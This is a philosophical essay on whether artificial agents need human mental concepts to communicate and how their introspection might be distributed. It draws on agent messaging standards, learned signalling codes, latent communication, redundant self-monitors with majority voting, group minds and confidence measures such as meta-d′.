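A robot that never talks to a nurse does not have to describe its own states with human concepts like "worried" or "unsure". Kammerer and Frankish write that artificial agents that communicate mainly with each other "will not be so constrained", and that they may develop very different forms of introspection if their self-monitoring evolves through self-improvement.

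This passage contains two claims. The first is that agents *need not* use human mental concepts with each other, which a single working system without those concepts would prove. The second is that agents *will not* use them, which Kammerer and Frankish predict only tentatively and only for agents that meet their condition. An agent could use the concept of belief without needing it, either because its designers built it in or because the agent learned to communicate from human writing.

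### Agents programmed with beliefs

Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, proposed building software from agents whose states consist of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. Modules in object-oriented programs already sent each other messages, but they could hold any data and respond to any kind of message. Shoham limited an agent's state to those four components and its messages to types such as informing, requesting, offering, promising and declining. An agent's beliefs can be about the world, itself or other agents.

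One of Shoham's examples is Calvin, a welding robot in a car factory. Brenda, who handles special orders, asks Calvin to commit to four more cars that day. Calvin replies that it cannot, because it has already committed to Alfred, who still has six cars waiting. Dashiel, the program that coordinates the plant, then orders Calvin to weld two of Brenda's cars before returning to Alfred's. Later, Calvin senses that it is low on lubricant and asks Dashiel when the next lubrication is due. Although this last exchange is between two machines, Shoham would still describe it in terms of what each believes and has committed to do.

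For Shoham, Calvin's beliefs were only a matter of how people find it useful to describe the robot. In his view, a component is an agent because a programmer has chosen to analyse and control it in mental terms. One could even describe a light switch as an obliging agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, which is coherent but pointless because we have a simpler mechanical description. Shoham therefore set three conditions for calling part of a machine a "belief". There must be a precise theory of belief that roughly matches the everyday notion, the part must obey the theory, and the theory must help people to analyse or design the machine. Without such conditions, he says, one might as well give the part an arbitrary label such as "F112".

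Shoham illustrates the third condition with computer networks. Suppose processor B knows that the network is working again and that processor A doesn't know this yet, so B holds back its next message. Researchers made this reasoning precise by treating a processor as knowing whatever is true in every state of the whole system compatible with the processor's own local state. Shoham points out that they could have replaced each statement about knowledge with a longer one about the processors' states. They kept the concept of knowledge because the longer statements were complex and obscured the reasoning. The concept helped the researchers, but the processors could have exchanged the same messages without it.

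### A message about rain

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, went further and put mental concepts into a standard for messages between agents from different developers. FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message in terms of what the sender believes and intends. The most basic type is "inform", and one of the standard's examples is a message in which agent *i* informs agent *j* that it is raining. If φ stands for "it is raining", the definition is

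precondition: B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)

intended effect: B*ⱼ*φ

Here B*ᵢ*φ means that *i* believes it is raining. Bif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* has a belief either way, and Uif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* is uncertain but leans one way. So *i* may send the message if it believes that it is raining, does not already believe that *j* has a view on the matter, and intends *j* to come to believe that it is raining. It does not have to find out what *j* thinks first.

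When the message arrives, *j* may conclude that *i* believes it is raining and wants *j* to believe it too. Whether *j* then believes it depends on how much it trusts *i*. If *i* had thought that *j* already suspected rain, it should have sent "confirm" instead. If the day was dry and *i* thought that *j* believed or suspected otherwise, it should have sent "disconfirm". *i* can use any of the three messages to tell *j* about the weather, but the choice between them depends on what *i* thinks *j* already believes or suspects.

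Other types of message are about the sender. Suppose one delivery robot asks another to take a box to an address, and the second replies "agree". FIPA defines this reply as informing the first robot that the second intends to make the delivery. An agent sends "cancel" to report that it no longer intends the receiver to do what it had asked, and "failure" to report that it intended to do something, tried, failed and no longer intends to do it. These messages are self-reports, and the standard defines them using the human concept of intention.

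To send "agree" sincerely, the second robot has to believe that it has the intention. FIPA ensures this with an axiom:

φ ⇔ B*ᵢ*φ, whenever φ ascribes a mental attitude to *i*

If the robot intends to deliver the box, it believes that it intends to, and it can never have this belief without the intention. The agents in the standard therefore know their own attitudes perfectly, but only because FIPA stipulates it. The standard doesn't explain how an agent would find out what it intends.

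FIPA also leaves the design of the agent open. An agent's goal might be an explicit entry in a data structure or implicit in the way a simple Java program runs. A program that sends "agree" and then calls its delivery routine could therefore count as intending to deliver the box, and as believing that it intends to, without representing an intention anywhere. The human concepts would appear in the definition of the message but not in the robot's representation of itself. FIPA required the name of each new message type to be an English word or abbreviation that suggests its meaning, which helps only human readers.

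### Beliefs that nobody can check

Suppose agent *i* announces on a dry day that it is raining. It broke the rules if it was lying, but not if it was mistaken. Engineers at another company can see the message and the weather, but they can't tell from these whether *i* was lying.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh (1999) objected to this kind of definition for a similar reason. He argued that most systems of communicating agents contain autonomous agents with different designs, and that nobody can determine their beliefs and intentions in a uniform way. FIPA acknowledged that testing whether an agent conforms to the formal definitions was an unsolved problem. It also set aside cases in which an agent might not want to be sincere, such as when it is protecting confidential information.

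Access to an agent's software would not always settle what the agent believes. One robot might store whether it is raining as a true-or-false entry, while another might compute a single number and respond to higher values by driving more slowly and covering its parcels. Engineers would have to decide how high the number must be to count as a belief that it is raining, and two teams could reasonably choose different thresholds.

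Singh proposed instead to define messages by the social commitments they create, using temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds at different times. Suppose a robot agrees at two o'clock to deliver a box by five. Under such a definition, its message commits it to the robot that made the request. It keeps the commitment if the box arrives by five and breaks it otherwise, unless the other robot has released it from the commitment. An auditor can check this from the log without knowing what either robot believed.

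Defining messages by commitments instead of mental states does not require new messages. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a set of messages by their effects on commitments while keeping the syntax compatible with FIPA's. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* similarly redefines an existing set of messages by the agents' social state instead of their mental states. Two robots could therefore exchange the same "agree" message under either kind of definition. This is good evidence that agents need not use human mental concepts to talk to each other, at least for messages that coordinate work. Commitment is also a human concept, but it concerns what agents owe each other rather than what is in their minds.

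But a commitment can omit something the other agent needs to know. Suppose the second robot is only 60 per cent confident of arriving by five. If the first robot knew this, it might want to keep a third one ready, but the commitment is the same whether the second robot is almost certain to arrive or barely expects to.

One solution is for the robot to report its confidence too, and to be held accountable for its accuracy over many deliveries. If it reports 70 per cent confidence before each of 100 deliveries and only 50 arrive on time, the shortfall is more than four times the standard error, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. An auditor could then check the reports as a group, even though no single report can be checked. But as with the squared fine, accuracy alone would not show that the robot was consulting its own state.

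Singh's objection also depends on how much outsiders can see. Researchers can now train classifiers on a language model's activations, and one might indicate whether the model represents the day as rainy. But they would need a new classifier for each model and access from the companies that run the models. So there is still no common method that everyone can use to determine the beliefs of agents from competing companies.

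### Reporting on the task

A more recent standard avoids the problem by leaving mental states out. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is for agents from different vendors, and one of its stated goals is to let them cooperate without access to each other's internal state. The agents instead track the state of a shared task. *Enum TaskState*, a docs.rs page for an A2A software library, lists the possible states: submitted, working, input required, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, authorisation required and unknown.

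Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines task states with these names in terms of processing, errors and missing input. Three of these states correspond closely to FIPA messages.

| Event | FIPA message | Task state |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes on a job | "Agree": the sender intends to do it | "Working": the agent is processing the task |
| The attempt does not succeed | "Failure": the sender intended to do it, tried, and no longer intends to | "Failed": the task finished with an error |
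| Somebody calls off the job | "Cancel": the sender no longer intends the receiver to do it | "Canceled": the task ended before completion |

The definitions in the last column don't refer to intentions. They also make it possible to detect some mistakes from the log alone. A task that is completed, failed, canceled or rejected cannot resume, so if an agent reports that it is working on a task it already reported as completed, something is wrong.

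"Input required" is the state that comes closest to a report about the agent's own knowledge. An agent might report it after noticing that it does not know which of two addresses a customer meant, which would involve monitoring its own knowledge. But a program that stops whenever the address field is blank would report the same state. In both cases, the other agent learns that it should send more information, but not whether the sender represented its own ignorance.

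None of these states expresses how confident an agent is. They show that agents can divide up work without mental concepts, but not that agents can tell each other about their minds without them. Agents can still talk about their minds in their messages, because A2A lets them exchange text such as "I'm not sure which address you mean". According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, each agent also has a human-readable description that is meant to help both users and other agents understand its purpose, so the same English text has to make sense to both.

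### A code learned from scratch

People chose the concepts in all these systems, but agents could instead learn their own code by trial and error. A small example shows what distinctions such a code might make.

Suppose a scout robot looks at a footbridge and sends one of three signals to a carrier robot, which cannot see the bridge. The signals mean nothing at first. The scout picks them at random and the carrier responds at random, but both become more likely to repeat whatever earns points. The carrier has three options:

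- **Cross.** This earns 10 points if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed.
- **Take a detour.** This always earns 6 points.
- **Inspect the bridge.** The carrier loses 1 point but then makes the right choice.

If the scout's evidence gives the bridge a probability *p* of being open, the carrier can expect to earn 10*p* by crossing, 6 by taking the detour, and 5 + 4*p* by inspecting. The detour is best when *p* is below 0.25, crossing is best when *p* is above about 0.83, and inspecting is best in between. The best possible code uses one signal for each of these ranges. Any signal can stand for any range, so there are six equally good codes, and two pairs of robots that each learned one of them separately would have a one in six chance of having learned the same one.

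No English word has the same meaning as the signal for the middle range. The signal covers a *p* of 0.5, when a person would say that she is unsure, but also a *p* of 0.8, when she would say that the bridge is probably open, and a *p* of 0.3, when she would say that it is probably closed. The boundaries depend on what the carrier can do with the information. If inspecting deducts *c* points, it is the best option only when *p* is between *c*/4 and 1 − *c*/6, and this range disappears once *c* reaches 2.4. The robots then need only two signals, with the boundary at 0.6, and neither signal expresses doubt, even though the scout's evidence is as uncertain as before.

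An agent's audience, even a single machine, can therefore influence which distinctions the agent reports. The influence need not favour human distinctions. Suppose two scouts both have a *p* of 0.5, one because of fog and the other because it has an old map that it could update in a minute. A carrier that can wait would benefit from a different signal for each case, though an English speaker might call both scouts unsure.

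It is less clear whether these signals are about the scout or the bridge. They carry information about both, since they depend on the scout's internal state as well as on the bridge. If the bridge stays open but an engineer alters the scout's stored map so that *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the scout's signal changes from the one for crossing to the one for inspecting.

That does not make the scout introspective, because a first-order explanation may be enough, as with the monkeys that declined to bet. The scout's network could convert its camera images and map entries directly into a signal, just as a hesitant voice can reveal doubt the speaker hasn't noticed. To introspect, the scout would need a separate estimate of its own uncertainty, which it could use, for example, to decide whether to look again before sending anything. Rewarding the robots for successful deliveries favours informative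 signals, but it favours such an estimate only if the estimate improves the signals or the scout's own decisions.

### Sending the state itself

Agents built from language models could also communicate by passing each other the numbers that their networks compute, without any code of signals. This is called latent communication, and the way most language models read text makes it possible.

For every token it has read, a transformer, the usual type of network in language models, stores two lists of numbers at each layer, called the key and the value. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value contains the information that those tokens receive from it. The model normally computes these lists by reading the text, but the software running it can instead insert lists that another model has already computed. The receiving model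 then continues as if it had read the text itself. This works directly when both models have the same weights. If their weights differ, developers have to train an additional network to convert one model's lists into a form the other can use.

The lists can preserve information that a short message would omit, but they are much larger than text. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each key and each value contains 1,024 numbers. The model then stores 65,536 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a report of 1,000 tokens takes about 131 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the same report in English.

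Sending a state is also different from representing it. Suppose one robot's model computes from a series of sensor logs that the footbridge is closed. Its harness copies the stored lists to a second robot, which then avoids the bridge. Nothing in this process needs to represent the first robot as believing anything. When a FIPA agent receives an "inform" message, it learns what the sender believes and can decide whether to trust the sender. The second robot, however, may receive only the information, and unless its harness labels the source, it may be unable to distinguish that information from something it read itself.

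Unlike the delivery robot's confidence estimate, a copied state cannot be wrong about the state it came from. A copy of the first robot's activations can be damaged or out of date, but it is no more a claim about the originals than a photocopy of a diary page is a claim about the page.

The first robot could still use introspection to decide what to send. If 131 megabytes is too much, it might transmit only the parts of its state that it is least certain about, which it would need some way to detect. The receiver might also learn to judge from the sender's activations how reliable they are. That would be closer to reading someone else's brain scan than to introspection. The networks in Farrell and colleagues' experiments did something similar when they distinguished another network's real attention scores from shuffled ones.

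Agents that send each other numbers instead of words may still be using human concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found patterns in Claude's activations that correspond to English words and influence its reasoning even when the words never appear in its output. Activations copied from such a model would contain those patterns too. With latent communication, an agent doesn't have to choose words, but how human its messages are still depends on how it learned to represent things.

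### Agents that talk in English

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish language-model agents that assist people from those that interact with one another. They divide the interactions between agents into performing tasks and simulating human behaviour. Agents that simulate people clearly need human mental concepts, even without a human audience. For example, a simulated shopper with no wants or expectations would be a poor model of a shopper.

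Agents that perform tasks together have reason to use human mental concepts mainly because it is convenient. Two models pretrained on human writing already share a large vocabulary, including ways to say that one is unsure, has changed one's mind or is trying to do something. Each can also predict how the other will respond to such statements. A new vocabulary would have to be enough of an improvement to justify the effort of learning it.

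This effort may be small for a single new term. Suppose an agent repeatedly needs 14 tokens to describe the conflict between sensors that the care robot's developers named "grelling". It could introduce a two-token name with a definition of 25 tokens. Each use of the name saves 12 tokens, so by the third use the agent has saved more tokens than the definition took. But the agent would have to write the definition in English, using human concepts such as disagreement, and explain the name again to every new partner. Agents could build up a specialised vocabulary this way, much as engineers do, without giving up the concepts they started with.

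Such statements are not better evidence of introspection just because only other agents hear them. A model that tells another it is confused may still be imitating human writing, and the second model would have trouble noticing because it learned from similar text to expect people to say such things. Researchers could extend the injection experiments to pairs of models by altering the first model's activations and checking whether its statements change to match and whether its partner then acts differently.

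Further training could move the agents' language away from ordinary English. Suppose developers train two agents to complete tasks together, deduct points for every token and give no reward for messages that people can understand. The agents might keep using English words but in new senses, as Gemma did when it offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that made its answers short. Developers who want to audit the messages have a reason to prevent this, since they are a human audience even though the agents never address them.

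Language-model agents that talk in ordinary English are a poor test of what Kammerer and Frankish predict, because their ways of describing themselves come mostly from human text and developers' training, not from autonomous self-improvement. They show that human concepts can persist without human listeners, but not that agents starting from nothing would choose these concepts.

Whether agents use mental concepts with each other may depend less on whether their audience is human than on how much they know about each other. Shoham quotes McCarthy's view that ascribing mental qualities is most useful for entities "whose structure is very incompletely known". Two copies of the same delivery robot know each other's structure, so one can send the other its planner's score and the age of a map entry. A robot from another company could not interpret these figures and would be better off knowing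 what the first robot takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve.

Those two categories are close to belief and desire, and agents that are opaque to each other might find them useful even with no person involved. By the same argument, they have much less reason to describe themselves as worried or as having experiences. Agents that shared the categories could still represent them differently. Kammerer and Frankish note that Aaron Sloman has identified significantly different ways for an artificial system to represent states that are themselves about something.

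## Could introspection be spread over many monitors or many agents?

Some of the strangers an artificial agent deals with may tamper with it. Drawing on work by the computer scientists Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman, Kammerer and Frankish suggest that systems open to attack could benefit from several independent monitors of the same processes. Biological minds are not vulnerable in the same way, so dividing introspection among a large number of monitors might be efficient for machines even if it is not for animals. Introspection in such machines could be far less unified than in humans.

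### Monitors that watch each other

If an agent has only one monitor, that monitor cannot independently check its own operation. A second monitor can watch the first, but then something must watch the second. Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, avoids this endless series by having the monitors watch each other.

In one of her designs, a component O perceives the world, plans and acts. Monitors M₁ and M₂ both watch O and each other. All three run at the same time, because if they took turns, a fault in O could stop it from ever handing over to the monitors.

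Kennedy had already built simple versions of this for a simulated vehicle that collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges itself. The vehicle's software consists of rules that trigger an action when a condition holds, and a monitor can read a record of which rules have recently fired. With two monitors, training and use have three phases:

1. Nothing attacks the vehicle, and both monitors learn the normal pattern of rule firing in O.
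2. Attacks on O begin, and the monitors take turns repairing it. While M₁ makes a repair, M₂ learns how M₁'s rules normally fire, and vice versa.
3. Attacks can now hit the monitors too. If M₁'s rules stop firing in the way M₂ has learned to expect, M₂ replaces the faulty part with a trusted backup.

M₂'s training data includes examples of M₁ repairing O, but none of M₁ repairing a monitor. The method therefore assumes that M₁ works in much the same way in both cases, which is reasonable if M₁ uses the same code for both. An odd pattern triggers a repair only if the vehicle's situation has also become unexpectedly worse.

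The monitors do not interpret the rules they monitor. But some of those rules make up the vehicle's perception and reasoning, so on the *de re* reading a monitor could represent a mental state, or an analogue of one, without representing it as mental.

Two monitors are not enough if one becomes hostile. Each might flag the other as faulty, and the hostile one could do damage by "repairing" healthy components. Kennedy therefore built a version with three monitors, each watching the other two, in which a majority vote decides whether a monitor may act. It worked in a restricted simulation, although training was harder because the monitors also had to learn what normal voting looks like.

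Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explains that the main advantage of a system with many monitors is that an intruder must disable all of them at once to avoid detection. He does not claim that anything like this system occurs in nature.

Sloman also gives reasons unrelated to intruders for having several monitors. It is often simpler to add a component that watches a controller and adjusts it than to design a controller for every circumstance. And an alarm that has to react quickly may rely on crude pattern matching, so it will sometimes go off needlessly or miss a real emergency. Another monitor can control when the alarm may interrupt what the system is doing. These reasons apply to animals too, and Sloman thinks layers of control evolved millions of years ago because animals needed them. The risk of intrusion adds a reason to have several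 monitors that do the same job.

### When three monitors disagree

Suppose three monitors check a delivery robot's planner for tampering. Each is wrong in 10 per cent of checks, whether or not anyone has tampered with the planner, and their errors are independent. On one check, one monitor reports tampering and the other two do not. Whether the robot should replace the planner depends on how many reports of tampering it requires.

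| Reports required | Tampering caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single monitor | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Only the majority rule beats a single monitor in both columns. Under this rule, the robot keeps its planner, and the other monitors have some reason to inspect M₁.

When three monitors split two to one, two opposing verdicts cancel out and leave the robot with only as much evidence as one monitor would provide. If someone has tampered with the planner in 1 of every 100 checks, a unanimous report of tampering is right 88 per cent of the time, but a two-to-one report is right only 8 per cent of the time. Acting on split votes is sensible if a repair just restores a clean copy, but not if it halts a delivery. Kennedy's requirement that the vehicle's situation also be getting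 worse would help, because it adds evidence that does not come from the monitors.

Now suppose an intruder makes M₁ give the wrong verdict every time. The majority is then right only if M₂ and M₃ are both right, so it is wrong in 19 per cent of checks. This is worse than relying on one healthy monitor, but better than relying on one captured monitor, which would always be wrong. Once the others replace M₁, the error rate returns to 2.8 per cent. But if the intruder captures two monitors, they can outvote the healthy one and have it replaced.

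Shared faults reduce the benefit even without an intruder. Suppose that in a fraction *c* of checks all three monitors rely on the same record and give the same verdict, which is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority's error rate is then

0.028 + 0.072*c*.

When *c* is 0.5, the error rate is 6.4 per cent, so half the benefit of voting is lost. When *c* is 1, three monitors are no better than one. Identical monitors also have the same security holes, so an attack that captures one can probably capture them all.

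Kennedy argues that the monitors need different models of what they watch, because otherwise one monitor's output would give no reason to doubt another's. For example, one monitor could track which rules fire while another compares successive snapshots of short-term memory. But monitoring takes computing time, and a mistaken intervention can disrupt the task.

The monitors in Kennedy's design coordinate, so it is not at the extreme of disunity. The first monitor to decide on an action broadcasts its decision, which holds the others back. The monitors could also combine their findings into a single account, such as "I suspect I made a mistake, but I may be wrong about that." Kennedy points out that "I" can refer to different things within such a sentence. Here it could refer first to M₁, which has the suspicion, then to O, which made the mistake, and then back to M₁, whose suspicion M₂ is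 questioning. A listener would hear one speaker, even though no single component had the whole thought.

### Is human introspection already disunified?

How much such a machine would differ from humans depends on how unified human introspection is. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich defend a theory based on a monitoring mechanism, which Schwitzgebel describes as working alongside a general theory of mind. In *Introspection, What?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) argues instead that people draw on many processes, that the mixture changes from case to case, and that most individual judgements come from several processes at once.

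Schwitzgebel illustrates this by trying to work out what he feels as he writes. He notices that his lips are pursed and his chest is tense. He thinks about his deadline, becomes more unsettled, and concludes that he is anxious about it. But he wonders whether he began with a vaguer tension, perhaps from too much coffee, that became anxiety about the deadline partly because he considered that explanation. He bases his judgement on bodily sensations, knowledge of his circumstances and a kind of experiment on himself. The emotion may also have influenced the judgement more directly, but he doubts that anyone can isolate this influence as the real introspective process.

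He also describes the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Christopher Hill as pluralists of a more limited kind. They hold that many mechanisms can produce introspective knowledge, but they tend to trace each judgement to just one. On their view, a person might use one mechanism to detect a pain and another to detect a mental image, without combining the two mechanisms.

Schwitzgebel's examples come largely from his own introspection, which he thinks often goes wrong. A defender of inner sense could also reply that background knowledge affects how people interpret a monitor's output, not whether they have one. Better evidence would come from injuries that remove one part of introspection and spare another. Such injuries have helped researchers distinguish parts of memory and vision, but Schwitzgebel, disagreeing with Nichols and Stich, says there is no comparable pattern for introspection.

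If Schwitzgebel is right, humans are well towards the disunified end of the scale, but for a different reason from Kennedy's vehicle. The vehicle's monitors exist to monitor, and one can take over when another fails, whereas the human processes mostly exist for other purposes, such as seeing and remembering, and contribute different things to a judgement. The two systems could therefore have similar values of *u*, the measure of unity, but respond differently to damage. Schwitzgebel also thinks introspection overlaps with perception and has no sharp boundary, so it may not be possible to list the human devices as D₁, D₂ and so on.

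### One mind or two hundred and one?

The boundary of the agent can be unclear too. Kennedy wanted to control a single agent, but she describes the version she tested as "multi-agent", with monitors that could read and modify each other's processing. M₂'s representation of M₁ can be part of an agent's introspection if both monitors belong to that agent, but if they belong to different agents, M₂ is observing another agent.

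In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson argue that there may be no fact about which description is right. Their example, adapted from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, is a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and communicates constantly with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. They assume that computers can have minds and that what matters is how a system processes information.

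If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only relay what their cameras and microphones pick up, there is one mind with many sensors. If Aleph and the robots each do a lot of thinking and exchange only messages that carry little information, there are 201 minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in the cases in between, where signals pass quickly and directly between the thinking parts of Aleph and the robots, but not so freely that the whole is clearly one mind.

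Suppose that twenty robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure or a weighted average, 54 per cent, and send it back to the robots, some of which might then revise their judgements. If Aleph predicts that one robot, A3, now represents the field as 60 per cent blue, and checks this against a signal from A3, Aleph is keeping track of a belief. This would be introspection if there were one mind, communication if there were 201, and not determinately either in a case between the two.

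Schwitzgebel and Nelson support this by imagining engineers who start with 201 separate minds and add connections one bit at a time until there is only one. It would be surprising if a single bit made the difference. They consider the objection that minds might merge suddenly, as water freezes at a particular temperature, but see no reason why every such system should change abruptly, or do so at exactly the right point.

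Another objection is that there must be a precise number of subjects, even if the connections vary smoothly, because experience cannot be present an indeterminate number of times. They reply that one added bit could then turn 201 streams of experience into one while every robot went on behaving and describing itself almost exactly as before. They also imagine 200 robots that share a processor. Each has 999,999 experiences in common with the others and one faint experience of its own. If removing the faint experiences would merge the robots into a single mind, someone with a switch could change the number of minds from 200 to one and back while hardly changing what anyone experienced. If removing them would not merge the robots, there would be 200 minds with exactly the same experiences, all produced by the same processor. Someone who thinks the number is always precise could accept either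 result, but would have to explain what determines the number.

### Whose states are a copy's "own"?

If two copies of a language model have the same weights but read different texts, they compute different activations, so it is fairly clear which copy a current state belongs to. This stays mostly true when the copies share a memory file. If one copy writes "I was unsure about clause 4" and the other reads it later, the second learns about the first as a person might learn about someone by reading their diary.

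Shared activations are harder to assign to one agent. Suppose two copies review the same contract, one for tax risks and the other for deadlines. The software processes the contract once, and both copies continue from the stored keys and values, as in latent communication. If the first copy then detects that its reading of clause 4 is unreliable, that reading belongs to the second copy too.

The working definition requires a system to represent its *own* states. The definition also refers to control, which suggests identifying the introspecting system by what the representation helps control. If the first copy's estimate makes only that copy reread clause 4, then that copy is the introspecting system. If the estimate goes to a controller that changes what both copies do, the pair is a better candidate for the introspecting system.

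This test works only when it is clear who controls what. In one of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's examples, robot A1 forms a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower, Aleph sends a plan of strength 2.6 to pick another, and the stronger plan wins wherever it came from. Control is then as hard to assign as the beliefs were. It is easier to assign for the two copies reviewing the contract, because their stored lists stay fixed while each goes on to compute its own activations. They are more like two people with identical memories than two robots sharing a processor. Copies that altered each other's activations at every step would be much closer to the ancillary case.

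Privileged access also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* makes a similar point about people whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Neither hemisphere's knowledge of its body is privileged relative to the other's, because they share one body. Likewise, the first copy may have access to its reading of clause 4 that no user has, but the second copy has the same access. The second copy's equally accurate report counts against privileged access if an experimenter treats that copy as an outsider, but not if the two copies are one system.

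Groups may also introspect at more than one level. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that if the robots and the whole ancillary system all have minds, the robots could tell Aleph what they believe, so that the whole could represent that three-quarters of its thinking about the field favours one figure. The larger mind would then introspect through communication between the smaller ones. A company might do something similar if it asked its departments whether they could carry out its plan and changed the plan in response. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) says that philosophers now widely accept companies, courts and states as agents, but tentatively argues that they lack phenomenal consciousness. This lack would rule out introspection under Stoljar's definition, but not under Kammerer and Frankish's.

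Schwitzgebel and Nelson propose adding a dimension to the map of possible introspection, running from processes that target one's own mind to processes that target someone else's. It could then be indeterminate how many systems are introspecting, even when at least one definitely is. Researchers could still find out which states a process represents and which actions it influences.

They also don't need an exact number to judge how much evidence the systems' reports provide. If 200 copies report the same fault after reading it off one shared set of activations, their agreement is like a vote among monitors with *c* equal to 1. It provides little more evidence than a single report, whether there are 200 introspecting systems or one.

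## What would different or similar forms of introspection reveal?

Kammerer and Frankish think that if artificial agents that improve their own self-monitoring end up with unfamiliar forms of introspection, researchers could use them to explore forms we don't yet know about. If the agents systematically end up with introspective devices and repertoires like ours, that would suggest that few possible forms are useful. This evidence would be weaker if the agents weren't independent, just as agreement among copies that share activations is weak evidence.

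Finding one unfamiliar form of introspection that works well would be enough to show that useful forms extend beyond the ones we know. If artificial agents converged on human-like forms, that would make it more likely that good forms are rare, but wouldn't prove it, because the agents might all have missed others.

### What makes a form a good one

Kammerer and Frankish's standard of efficient control requires an unfamiliar form of introspection to be useful, and its usefulness depends on the system. Suppose a device estimates how much energy each plan will use. In a drone with a small battery, it increases successful deliveries from 80 in 100 to 84, but running it uses enough power to lose one of those deliveries, so the net gain is three. A robot that runs on mains power gains nothing from the same device and still uses power to run it.

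If ten kinds of drone all developed energy monitoring, we would learn something about drones but not much about minds in general. We would learn more if the same form of introspection appeared in systems with different bodies and tasks. Kammerer and Frankish suggest comparing only minds sophisticated enough to benefit from introspection. They think that even among these minds, some forms might be efficient for a wide variety and others for almost none.

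Kammerer and Frankish also give a reason to expect that good forms of introspection remain undiscovered. Scientists who model human beliefs, desires and emotions might find patterns that human introspection does not detect but that would help people control themselves. Kammerer and Frankish accept that evolution and culture may already have found all the useful patterns. But these processes do not always find the best solution, and it would be strange if they had missed nothing.

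### Recognising an unfamiliar form

It may be hard to notice a form of introspection that we have no words for. Suppose a delivery robot develops its own way of monitoring itself, and engineers find an internal value, *q*, that rises shortly before the robot abandons a plan. They might call it doubt, but *q* is actually high when a plan uses a lot of energy and relies on beliefs the robot has formed since it last restarted. New beliefs are often unreliable, so *q* will usually be high when a person would be doubtful.

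To tell the two descriptions apart, the engineers need cases where they conflict. They could give the robot a new belief that it has confirmed many times and an old one that it has good reason to distrust. If *q* follows the belief's age rather than its reliability, "doubt" is the wrong label. They would also have to set *q* by hand, as with the confidence estimate, to check whether it influences what the robot does.

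One set of tests could still mislead researchers. Browning and Veit recommend several independent tests that involve different senses and rely on different background assumptions. If *q* behaved the same way whether the robot planned from camera images, grip readings or stored maps, it would be less likely to be a by-product of one task.

### Where a difference in reports comes from

Researchers who cannot look inside a system have to rely on its behaviour, including its reports. Suppose two care robots face the same resident, and one reports being unsure while the other reports being calm. The difference may come from the robots' first-order states, their introspective devices or how their speech systems word the result.

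Kammerer and Frankish propose separating these sources in people by collecting introspective reports during a task, such as a perceptual one. If people's reports differ but their performance does not, this is evidence that they introspect differently. Kammerer, Florian Cova and Maxence Gaillard have already used questionnaires and interviews in this way. They studied people who performed equally well on a perceptual task but disagreed about whether visual experience "overflows", meaning roughly that it contains more than a person can report.

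Equal performance mainly helps to rule out differences in the first-order states. People may still describe the same introspective output differently because they speak different languages or hold different theories of the mind. One remedy is to compare the same person's reports at different times, since much else about the person stays the same. Kammerer and Frankish, for example, suggest studying how meditation changes people's reports about their ordinary mental lives.

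Writers on meditation also disagree about convergence. Some claim that all meditative techniques lead to the same state of "pure consciousness", which has no specific content. Others claim that different traditions teach people to classify their mental states differently, perhaps because the traditions start from different theories. If meditators from several traditions did agree, we would want to know whether they had read the same books, since that could explain their agreement.

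Machines built from separate components allow a more direct test. Engineers could swap the two care robots' speech systems. If the robot that used to say "calm" now says "unsure", and the other now says "calm", the difference came from how the speech systems word the reports. If the reports stay the same, the engineers could swap the introspective devices next. Such swaps would be much harder in a language model, where the same layers may contribute to all three stages.

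### Measuring introspection through confidence

In *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming proposes a way to study introspection without examining a system's internal workings. He suggests studying confidence with the methods of psychophysics, the study of how people's judgements depend on measurable features of what they perceive. This approach aims to separate introspective capacity from first-order processes and response biases.

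The best-known measure of this kind, meta-d′, builds on d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. Barrett, Dienes and Seth describe meta-d′ as the d′ that would have produced the observer's confidence ratings if the observer had used all the information available for the original decision.

Suppose four robots look at blurred pictures, decide whether a parcel is to the left or right of a door, and mark each answer "sure" or "unsure". For the table, suppose also that their noise follows a bell curve and that none of them favours left or right.

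| Robot | Right answers | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 84% | 59% | 36% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 84% | 82% | 42% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 69% | 59% | 36% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Robot A bases its answer and its confidence on the same internal reading, and says "sure" when the reading is at least one standard deviation from the midpoint. Robot B answers equally well but is sure of many more of its mistakes. B's meta-d′ is the sensitivity (d′) that a robot using all of its information would need to produce B's confidence ratings. Such a robot with a d′ of 1 would be sure of 59 per cent of its right answers and 36 per cent of its wrong ones, as B is, so B's meta-d′ is 1. Much of the information that B uses to answer does not affect its confidence.

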